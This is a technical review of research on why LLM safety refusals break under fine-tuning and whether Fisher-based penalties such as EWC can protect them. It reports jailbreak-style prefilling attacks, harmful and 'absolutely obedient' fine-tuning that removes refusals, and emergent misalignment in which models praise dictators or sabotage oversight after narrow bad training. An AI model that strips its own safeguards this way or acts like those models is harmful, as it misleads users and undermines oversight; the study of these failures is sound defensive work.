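Wei and colleagues' model stopped refusing even though the weights that refusal depended on were frozen, and Guo and colleagues restored refusal with only ten examples. Both results would make sense if a model learns its behaviours in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict web text, and safety training mostly changes which of those behaviours it uses. Training in a skill such as multiplication would then be a different kind of change, because it adds an ability the network did not have.

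A simple model makes the claim more precise:

$$p(y\mid x) = g(x)\,p_R(y\mid x) + \big(1-g(x)\big)\,p_C(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_R$ describes the refusals the model could write, $p_C$ describes the helpful answers it could write, and $g$, which ranges from 0 to 1, switches between them. On the selection view, pretraining supplies $p_R$ and $p_C$, safety training raises $g$ for harmful requests, and later fine-tuning lowers it again. Teaching the model multiplication, however, would mean changing $p_C$ itself.

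### Refusal in the first few tokens

If safety training only triggers an ability to refuse that a model already has, a model without that training should refuse properly once something else triggers that ability. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested this on base models. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned how to continue a refusal from pretraining alone.

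On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mostly changed how a reply begins. Starting the chat model's reply with a harmful answer instead of a refusal confirms this. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answers a plain harmful request, but it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when its reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% after 40 tokens. Ordinary safety data does little to train a model to recover from a harmful start, because people don't write examples in which an assistant starts explaining how to build a bomb and then declines.

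Harmful fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of a response most. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues then changed the training loss to constrain changes in the probabilities of the first five tokens strongly and those of later tokens only weakly. After full training on the harmful examples, ASR was 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% with the standard one. After training on SAMSum, a harmless summarisation dataset, ASR was 3.2% with the new loss and 23.4% with the standard one, and the summaries were nearly as good. The new loss reduced performance more on GSM8K, where maths accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

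This is good evidence that whether Llama-2 refuses depends on the first few tokens of its reply. Refusal could still depend on many weights, since a transformer uses the same weights at every position in the text. The reliance on early tokens also comes from how the model is trained. When Qi and colleagues added 256 examples in which a harmful reply breaks off into a refusal, the attack success rate after 40 harmful tokens dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change from training in stages, which nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100.

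Deeper refusals still fit the selection view if the model can select again at each token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that it has the information to do so. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The model's internal state at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text, even though the model had been writing the harmful answer. The distinction was clearer when the marker came later in the answer.

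### Reversion to pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility by the amount of data behind each behaviour. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. Suppose the model compresses a large pretraining set $D_1$, a small alignment set $D_2$ and an even smaller new set $D_3$. If $\gamma_i$ measures how badly it compresses $D_i$, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ is the relative size of the new set, their theorem states that

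$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The paper's analogy is two springs in series, where the weaker spring does nearly all the stretching. The theorem assumes that the model learns all three sets together and each follows a particular distribution. In real fine-tuning, the model learns the new data last and alone, so the theorem is at best a guide.

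Their experiments are more direct. They saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning a base model and collected each one's answers. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training back towards the base model gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin (0.167 against 0.235) and once by only 0.0002. In another test, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster. This effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

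None of this is specific to values. The 27 comparisons included Alpaca's ordinary instructions, and going back was easier there too. On this theory, a skill learned from a few thousand examples should be as fragile as a refusal learned from a few thousand, and a value present throughout the pretraining text should be as durable as grammar. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* extends the theory to single examples. It argues that the examples that pull a model hardest towards pretraining are those where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the new targets. The same should be true of examples that teach skills.

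### Routing harmful requests to a refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that safety training teaches a model to connect its existing representation of a harmful request to a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this connection. As part of their evidence, they computed the Fisher information for each block of weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on refusals and on science questions from the SciQ test, keeping the 64 most sensitive directions per block. The most sensitive direction held 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science. After extra safety training and then fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sensitivity along the most sensitive direction of one matrix in the last layer had grown 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science.

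They also examined what each layer would output if it were the last. In the fine-tuned model, support for refusal words still rose through the layers, but support for compliant words rose earlier and higher. This is the override that the freezing experiment suggested.

Copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones. This is weak evidence of where in the network the damage occurred. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that state, so copying it should transfer nearly all of the first token's probabilities wherever the damage is. Copying earlier layers transferred less, which is more informative because it means that some of the damage arises late.

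Refusal recovered quickly even after longer training. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca samples had raised ASR to 74.8% in a model with 256 extra safety examples and 67.6% in one with about 10,000, and 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusal. The repair barely changed scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. In the first model, MMLU had fallen from 66.5% to 30.6% and recovered only to 32.7%. These results don't establish that refusal is stored like a switch and knowledge is not, because the repair data contained refusals but no knowledge questions, and nobody tried a repair with 50 knowledge questions. The other tests during the repair also measured knowledge and reading, so they would not show whether a model had started refusing everything.

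Beginning the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate after the 100-example run from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with more safety data, without any further training. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety representations survived. But a refusal prefix worked just as well on Qi and colleagues' base models, which had no safety training to preserve. The drop therefore supports the idea that pretraining supplies the refusals, but it is little evidence either way on whether anything from safety training was left.

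The comparison with skills has a similar problem. The same 100 Alpaca examples lowered SciQ accuracy from 90.9% to 77.4% in a Llama model trained on SciQ, a much smaller change than the rise in ASR. But the model had already scored 92.6% before any SciQ training, so the test compared a refusal habit added late with knowledge from pretraining. Ji and colleagues' theory would predict this difference between any two behaviours trained on such different amounts of data.

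### Displaced or erased

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, claim that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential regions of weight space without erasing it. They fine-tuned six models on Dolly and compared each example's loss before and after. For Llama-2 7B, the correlation between the two losses was 0.992 on HEx-PHI's harmful instructions, 0.056 on Dolly and −0.055 on Alpaca. The lowest correlation on harmful text across the six models was 0.771. They also varied the weights of Llama-3 8B in two directions to map the curvature of the loss, and found that its pattern changed by 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for Alpaca.

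These figures measure how well a model predicts harmful text, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A model could have high losses on the same requests before and after fine-tuning and still have begun to answer them. A change in the relative losses on instructions is also to be expected after training on instructions. The comparison needs a control using text unrelated to either set, such as legal contracts or German poetry. If the correlation there were also 0.99, the result would only show that fine-tuning barely changes the relative losses on text it doesn't train on. The losses on harmful text are also oddly high. An average of 8.5 per token means a typical probability of about 0.0002 for each correct token, far below what is usual for fluent English, so the formatting of the prompts may have affected the measurement.

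The repair method built on this idea changes the LoRA weights to make harmful text less likely, using the curvature of the loss on Dolly to avoid damaging the new task. It reduced the share of harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1 8B, and from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B. But it did not fully restore the old disposition. When a reply already began with four tokens of compliance, the repaired Llama gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, against 47.4% for the original model.

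### Narrow training that shifts many values

The evidence so far concerns refusal. Emergent misalignment involves many values at once. Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that a model they trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to learn less from the code than from what it implies about the kind of author who would write it.

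Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training on 6,000 pieces of bad advice about health, law or car maintenance was enough to produce the effect, as was reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse also became misaligned, so the effect is more than a loss of refusal. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal states into many directions, few of them active at once. They picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million directions whose activity had grown most after bad training, then the ten of those that best controlled misalignment. The strongest corresponds to a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's internal states caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' states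 suppressed the misalignment.

Persona features also appear in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found them in four models, where adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to pretraining documents about villains and domination. Nadaf extracted a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before training it on a narrow bad behaviour, by having the model read identical answers after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Removing this subspace from the model's internal states throughout the training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers 45.4% of the time. However, removing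 it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may have blocked the model's ability to play any bad character.

If a single control governs all of a model's values, honesty should change along with the others, and to some extent it does. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the MASK score to as much as 79.4%, well above the original score, but the lowest rate of misaligned answers was still 20.8%. Honesty and general good conduct are therefore connected, but restoring honesty did not fully restore good conduct.

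Other findings also fit a handful of partly linked controls better than a single one. Wang and colleagues found ten useful directions, and when they trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, deception and sabotage of oversight increased without broad misalignment. Removing Nadaf's subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict the unevenness from the model's internal states before the bad training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately because a single rate hides differences between models. It treats why misalignment generalises so broadly as an open question.

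Skills probably have such controls too. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in maths and science. The 6,000 examples are unlikely to have erased its mathematical ability, but its score on a maths test with ordinary prompts would still collapse. We would say that the model kept the skill and lost its honesty, because we count a skill as present if even one prompt elicits it, but judge a disposition by average behaviour. Part of the apparent difference in storage therefore comes from how we define skills and dispositions.

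### Skills that return as quickly

Fast recovery does not distinguish values from skills and knowledge, because those can also come back quickly after being lost. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on the invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, they retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which covered facts that the retraining did not mention. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, so the model had kept the facts but stopped giving them in answer to questions. When they retrained only after the new training had finished, accuracy still reached 96%.

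They saw the same pattern in safety. Ten examples that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to call itself an absolutely obedient agent cut its refusal rate on AdvBench from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. So the speed of Guo and colleagues' repair is not evidence that refusal is stored in a special form.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how so much can vanish and return at once. In their simplest model, each fact has a key, a vector that represents its subject:

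$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All facts share the part μ, each fact has its own part $e_i$, and α sets how much they share. If the new answers all come from one region of the vocabulary, the errors on the new facts have a common direction, $\bar\delta$. Training then moves the internal state of every old fact at a rate of about $-\alpha\bar\delta$. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the shift makes the model favour answers from the new region. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift begins to hurt them too, and training reverses it. Recall of the old facts then partly recovers without the model seeing them again.

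At the same time, a slower, lasting loss builds up as changes specific to each fact accumulate. Which kind of loss dominates depends on the new data. In their experiments, new answers from one region caused the sudden, reversible collapse, and new answers from the whole vocabulary caused steady loss. Guo and colleagues' results are similar, with a sudden loss of refusal after 100 examples and a deeper decline in general ability after 5,000.

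The selection view therefore describes refusal well, but it doesn't separate values from skills, because both need access as well as content. Refusal is distinctive because pretraining already supplies nearly all its content, since base models can write refusals. Fine-tuning can thus erase little except the access. This may not be true of a value that requires hard judgement, such as being honest about uncertain evidence.

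### Guarding a switch with a weight penalty

One advantage of a selection mechanism is that a penalty may have little to protect. If half of the measured sensitivity lies along one direction per block, a penalty on those directions could leave almost everything else free to change. The persona subspace also looks favourable for a penalty. Nadaf found that the loss was about seven times as curved along the corresponding directions in weight space as along random ones. If it had been flat, movement along them would have been hard to penalise.

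The drawback is that a small movement can change the behaviour completely. Suppose that refusal leads compliance by 2 in log-odds, and that a movement of 0.1 along one direction cancels the lead. If that direction is spread evenly over a million weights, each weight has to move by only 0.0001, which a diagonal penalty barely resists. Once the lead is gone, a model that picks its most likely first token switches abruptly from refusing the request to answering it, whereas damage to a skill made of many parts tends to show up gradually, as a few more wrong answers.

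Zheng and colleagues tried EWC on their biography model, where the loss was almost entirely one of access:

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| EWC, λ = 10⁶ | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| EWC, λ = 10⁷ | 9.3% | 94.4% |
| Seven lowest layers frozen, early stopping | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

EWC barely helped, and making it ten times stronger hurt the new task without protecting the old one. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the Fisher scores failing to identify the lowest layers, where the shift began. Freezing those layers worked better, so restricting changes to weights can protect access if it covers the right ones. In the safety test, freezing the lowest six layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat cut the jailbreak rate after the obedience training from 99.8% to 1.2%, though this alone doesn't show whether the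 frozen model had learned its new identity. Guo and colleagues found the largest change in the last layer. Both findings may be right if a shift that starts in the lowest layers has its main effect near the output, but they would lead a developer to protect different weights.

Knowing which internal states control a model's values may not help protect them either. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along the persona subspace, the network reached the same state in other ways and still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the block. Blocking directions taken instead from the weight changes of models that had already become misaligned did slightly better, lowering the rate from 22.6% to 20.9%.

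The choice of tokens used to measure importance may matter as much as the choice of weights. A typical refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat is hundreds of tokens long, and importance averaged over all of them mostly measures the ability to continue a refusal, which even a base model has. Scores computed on the first five tokens would come closer to measuring the decision to refuse.

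## Whether importance scores detect a settled value and stay accurate

Premise 2 requires importance scores to find the weights that carry a value and to stay accurate during training, and there are reasons to doubt both. Safety training is meant to make a model as certain as possible that it should refuse a harmful request. This is a problem for EWC because small changes to a very certain model's weights hardly affect its outputs, so its Fisher scores are low.

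### A refusal too certain to register

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability $p = 0.999$. The true Fisher with respect to the log-odds of refusing is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001. The empirical Fisher, with a refusal as the label, is $(1-p)^2$, or 0.000001. Later in the same refusal, the model might choose between "can't" and "cannot", with probability 0.7 on one of them. The true Fisher for that choice is 0.21, so by this measure the wording is about 210 times as important as the decision to refuse.

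Small reductions in the refusal logit have little effect on the refusal rate. Lowering the logit by 1 leaves the rate at 99.7%, and lowering it by 4 leaves it at 95%. But lowering it by 8 cuts the rate to 25%. For that change, EWC's quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.032, while the actual value is 1.37, about 43 times as large.

EWC can therefore protect a hesitant model's refusals better than those of a model that is almost certain to refuse. In a simple example, the logit is a single weight, λ = 1, and the new task pulls the logit down with a constant force of 0.01. EWC stops the movement where its own force, the Fisher times the distance moved, reaches 0.01. A hesitant model that refuses 90% of the time has a Fisher of 0.09, so its logit falls by only 0.11 and it still refuses 89% of the time. The certain model has a Fisher of only 0.001, so its logit falls by 10 and it then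 refuses only 4% of the time.

Setting λ to 10 would protect the certain model, whose logit would fall by only 1. A larger λ would be enough for EWC if every protected example were equally certain, because only the relative sizes of the scores would matter. But a refusal contains many tokens, some far less certain than others. The larger λ also makes the penalty on the choice between "can't" and "cannot" ten times as strong, which may restrict the model's learning for no benefit.

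Real models show a similar pattern of little change followed by a sudden drop. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and measured how often they still refused. Each model stayed safe within a region around its original weights, termed a "safety basin", then lost its safety almost like a step function. Inside a flat basin, a score based on small changes is a poor measure of how close the edge is. However, the test looked for refusal phrases, so a model too damaged to write a coherent sentence would also count as unsafe, and some of the drop may be a general breakdown. Fine-tuning also doesn't move weights in random directions, so the width of the basin doesn't necessarily predict how much fine-tuning a model can undergo before it becomes unsafe.

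### Scores that still register certain answers

Liu and Chang blame the same weakness, which they call gradient vanishing, for much of EWC's poor performance in image classifiers. Their remedy, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every logit while computing importance. This turns confident correct predictions into confident errors, which produce large gradients.

MAS also avoids the problem when it uses logits, since it doesn't convert them into probabilities. In the one-logit example, the scores are:

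| Score | Decision to refuse (0.999) | Choice of wording (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.000001 | 0.09 |
| MAS on the logit | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| Fisher with reversed logits | 0.998 | 0.49 |

The last two scores rank the decision above the wording. But the reversed score no longer estimates how much the model's outputs will change, so the KL argument for the penalty doesn't apply to it. Using it assumes that the answers the model is certain of are the ones worth keeping.

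That assumption worked well in image tests. On CIFAR-100, models that learned half of the classes first and then five more groups reached a final accuracy of 14.6% with EWC, 35.4% with MAS and 50.2% with EWC-DR. Liu and Chang also trained a vision-language model on four tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on the second task, which asks whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, fell from about 73% to 52.1% with EWC and 66.5% with EWC-DR. Both versions learned the last task equally well. But reversing the logits also makes the importance scores much larger, so some of the gain could come from a stronger penalty rather than a better ranking of the parameters. None of these tasks involved refusal.

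Another remedy is to measure importance before the model becomes certain. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that a Fisher computed after training converged gave an EWC penalty about one ten-thousandth the size of the ordinary loss, too small to have any effect. The researchers instead computed the Fisher at the tenth pass over the data. SI and the stored gradients in *Fishers for Free?* also include information from earlier in training, when mistakes still produced large gradients. They might therefore detect a settled refusal that EWC misses, though only the developer could use them this way.

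### Why concentrated sensitivity is not the same as high sensitivity

Measurements on real refusals seem to support the opposite conclusion, because sensitivity was strongly concentrated in a few directions. Guo and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, each of which gives the sensitivity along one direction. For refusals, one direction per block held 49% of the measured sensitivity. The top five held 66%, compared with 52% for science questions. The contrast was greatest near the output. In the second-to-last layer, the top direction held 72% for refusals and 22% for science.

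These figures are shares of a total, and the total itself can be very small. Extra safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues for refusal by a factor of roughly 100 across most layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had become flatter and more stable, but the eigenvalues could also have shrunk because the model became more certain of its refusals. They computed the empirical Fisher on examples from the safety training set itself. If training raised the typical probability of each word in those refusals from 0.5 to 0.95, the factor $(1-p)^2$ would fall from 0.25 to 0.0025, also a 100-fold drop. A developer who kept the same λ after extra safety training would then have a penalty about 100 times weaker.

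Rescaling can correct a difference in overall size between sets of importance scores. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) rescales each new task's Fisher information to match the average size of the first task's before adding it to the running total, so that protection depends on each weight's relative importance. A developer could do the same when combining scores for refusals with scores for skills. This would not correct the imbalance between tokens within a refusal.

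Some of the apparent concentration comes from the small sample. The empirical Fisher averages the matrices $g_i g_i^{\top}$, where $g_i$ is the gradient on example $i$. Each of these matrices has a single sensitive direction, so 100 examples can give at most 100 such directions, even in a block with tens of millions of weights. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) notes that the empirical Fisher is rank-deficient whenever there are fewer examples than weights. The comparison with science is more informative, because Guo and colleagues used 100 examples of each.

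Similar wording could explain that difference. If most refusals begin with nearly the same apology, their gradients will share a large component, which will dominate the Fisher matrix. Science answers have less wording in common. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the gradient from a single general refusal closely matched the direction of a whole batch, and that different safety examples pushed the model in almost the same direction. A few examples may therefore be enough to protect the usual refusal, but they may miss other expressions of a broader value, which may use different words and have different gradient directions.

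### An old score at new weights

A score that is accurate at the anchor may become inaccurate as training moves the weights. In the one-logit example, the Fisher rises from 0.001 to 0.25 as the refusal rate falls from 99.9% to 50%, but EWC keeps using 0.001. If training kept the original anchor but recomputed the Fisher at every step, the penalty would become stronger as the refusal became less certain. The same pull of 0.01 would then lower the logit by only about 1.75, and the model would still refuse 99.4% of the time.

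Recomputing the scores requires access to the protected examples during later training, so EWC would lose its advantage of needing no old data. One compromise is to update the scores between rounds of training, as *SafeAnchor* (2026) does with its safety directions.

Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest that sensitivity can change quickly in a language model. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sensitivity to refusal in the last layer had grown 11.2-fold along its main direction, while most of the middle layers had become less sensitive. A penalty based on the earlier sensitivities would be too weak in the last layer and too strong in most of the middle layers.

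Guo and colleagues think this late sharpening helps explain the loss of refusal. The sharpening could also be a result of that loss, because the empirical Fisher uses refusals as labels and rises when the model stops predicting them. But a general loss of confidence would tend to raise the scores in every layer, and the scores fell in the middle layers, which suggests that training also changed which layers refusal is most sensitive to.

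### How training can curve towards refusal

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how training that initially avoids the sensitive directions can later move into them. The paper starts from the observation that ordinary fine-tuning often does a lot of harm to refusal, although random updates of a reasonable size should do almost none. If refusal depends on $d$ directions among $n$ weights, a random update has on average only a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions, which is about one part in a billion for ten directions and eight billion weights.

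Their answer is that fine-tuning follows a curved path. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss at the anchor, $F$ the Fisher matrix for safe responses, and $P$ the projection onto its $d$ most sensitive directions. Their "Alignment Instability Condition" has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity. The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\kappa$, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
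2. Initial orthogonality. The new task's gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$ for a small ε.
3. Curvature coupling. As the weights move, the new task's gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, so $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\rVert \ge \gamma$. Here $\nabla g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the new loss.

The third condition comes from looking at acceleration as well as velocity. If the weights move continuously downhill, their velocity is $-g(\theta)$. Differentiating once more gives an acceleration of $(\nabla g)g$, and after a time $t$ the change in the weights is

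$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

The first term is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but the second need not be.

A two-weight example shows how this works. Suppose weight $a$ has no effect on refusal, the loss in refusal is $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2$, and the new task's loss is $-a-ab$. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient has no $b$ component, so training initially changes only $a$. But $b$ changes at a rate equal to $a$, so as $a$ grows like training time $t$, $b$ grows like $t^2/2$ and the loss in refusal grows like $t^4/8$.

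Springer and colleagues prove two theorems for the general case. The first says that movement into the sensitive directions reduces the probability of the safe responses:

$$\Delta u \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta-\theta^*)\rVert^2 - O(\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^3)$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the average fall in their log-probability. The second says that the three conditions force the weights into those directions:

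$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2 - O(\varepsilon t) - O(t^3)$$

Putting the main term of the second theorem into the first gives

$$\Delta u \gtrsim \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

The corollary in the paper has an extra factor of the curvature κ, which counts the curvature twice because the definition of γ already includes $F^{1/2}$. The proof in the appendix gives $\gamma^2t^4$, without the extra factor.

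A bigger difficulty is the error term in the first theorem. The total movement grows linearly with $t$, so the error is of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The fourth-power law therefore needs a better bound on the error, although a more careful proof might supply one. The main theorems also assume that the sensitive directions are fixed. An appendix allows them to rotate, but then the curvature coupling must be strong enough to outweigh the rotation. Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable under their conditions, but that doesn't show that a particular model and dataset meet those conditions.

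Some of Guo and colleagues' results fit the theory. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that matched least. ASR was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing data by its initial gradient helped, but most of the damage remained. They also tried ASAM, a training method that favors flatter regions of the new task's loss and so should reduce curvature coupling. In the model with about 10,000 extra safety examples, ASAM lowered ASR after training on 100 examples from 59.6% to 42.1%. But the ASAM runs used a smaller batch size, so flatness may not explain the whole improvement.

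### Predicting damage from the Fisher at the anchor

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They computed gradients on 100 safe responses, used a random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers, and built a Fisher matrix from these. The Fisher eigenvalues fell sharply for every type of weight matrix, although 100 responses could reveal at most 100 sensitive directions per matrix.

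They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and gave each resulting weight change $\Delta W$ an overlap score:

$$\text{OS} = (R\,\text{vec}(\Delta W))^{\top}F\,(R\,\text{vec}(\Delta W))$$

The operation vec turns the matrix into a list of numbers, and $R$ is the random projection. A high score means that training moved the weights a long way in directions that matter for safe responses. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. After full fine-tuning, the average ratings were:

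| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to cause harm | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The overlap scores for bad medical and risky financial advice were similar to those for openly harmful answers, while the scores for SAMSum, GSM8K and random Alpaca examples were much lower. The chosen Alpaca examples did great damage, but their overlap scores did not clearly separate them from the harmless datasets. This failure matters because a developer can recognise bad medical advice by reading it but would see nothing wrong with these examples. The maths problems also made Qwen almost as harmful as the bad advice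 did, despite their lower overlap.

The size of the weight change also complicates the comparison. Doubling a change in the same direction quadruples its overlap score, so a dataset can score highly just by moving the weights further. Dividing each score by the squared size of the change would show whether direction matters apart from size.

The test also does not check the curved path directly. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling γ, because computing the necessary second derivatives would have taken too much compute. The overlap score instead uses a Fisher matrix fixed at the anchor, in the same quadratic form as a full-matrix version of EWC. Its partial success is mildly encouraging for penalties, because it suggests that the old Fisher matrix can still carry information about damage at the end of training.

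Under LoRA, however, the scores no longer clearly tracked harm. Springer and colleagues suggest either that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which make the old Fisher less reliable, or that curvature matters more when updates are so constrained. LoRA did not always cause harm, though. LLaMA's rating was 1.10 after LoRA training on either SAMSum or GSM8K, slightly below its original 1.11.

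### A drift with a spring attached

The theorems describe training without a penalty. To see what a penalty changes, take the drift in the two-weight example and call the movement in the sensitive direction $u$. Without a penalty, $u' = t$, so $u$ reaches 2 at $t = 2$. A penalty of strength 10 adds a restoring force:

$$u' = t - 10u \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad u(t) = \frac{t}{10} - \frac{1}{100} + \frac{e^{-10t}}{100}$$

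Now $u$ reaches only 0.19 at $t = 2$, and the loss in refusal is 0.018 instead of 2. The drift still begins, but the penalty counters it. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) gives a more general version of this argument. Near the anchor, and with a diagonal Fisher matrix, the EWC force is approximately λ times the gradient of the old loss, so it opposes any movement that increases the old loss.

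Springer and colleagues' result is more damaging to methods that rely on the initial gradient than to EWC. In the two-weight example, a check at the start of training would find nothing wrong. Projecting every update away from $b$ would work there, but only because the sensitive direction doesn't change. If it rotated, a fixed projection wouldn't resist changes in the new direction. EWC's scores would also be outdated, but EWC would still resist changes to any weight with a score above zero.

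That resistance only helps if the score is large enough. If the restoring force in the example had a strength of 0.001, like the Fisher value of the very certain refusal, $u$ would still reach almost exactly 2. A penalty that can correct a curved path can therefore still fail because the refusal's importance score is too low.

de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, analyse how much forgetting EWC allows when the penalty is strong compared with the curvature of the new task. Training stops when the two forces on each weight balance, which gives a movement of $\delta_i = -g_i/(\lambda F_i)$. If the true Fisher matrix is diagonal, the resulting loss on the old task is approximately

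$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\delta_i^2 = \sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{2\lambda^2F_i}$$

When the new task pulls equally on all weights, those with the lowest importance cause the most forgetting. Moving them a given distance does less damage, but EWC lets them move so much further that the total damage is greater. This is the same odd result as with the certain refusal, and it occurs even when the quadratic approximation is exact.

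Real Fisher matrices are not diagonal, and de Haan and colleagues show that their bound on EWC's forgetting grows with the number of weights. They also call fixed curvature estimates a basic limitation of penalties, because the old task's sensitivity changes as training moves the weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) addresses only the first problem. Besides a diagonal penalty on the LoRA weights, it tries Kronecker-factored versions, which use pairs of smaller matrices to represent interactions among a layer's weights. Such a penalty could detect a direction spread over many weights, but it would still become outdated if the layer's sensitivity changed.

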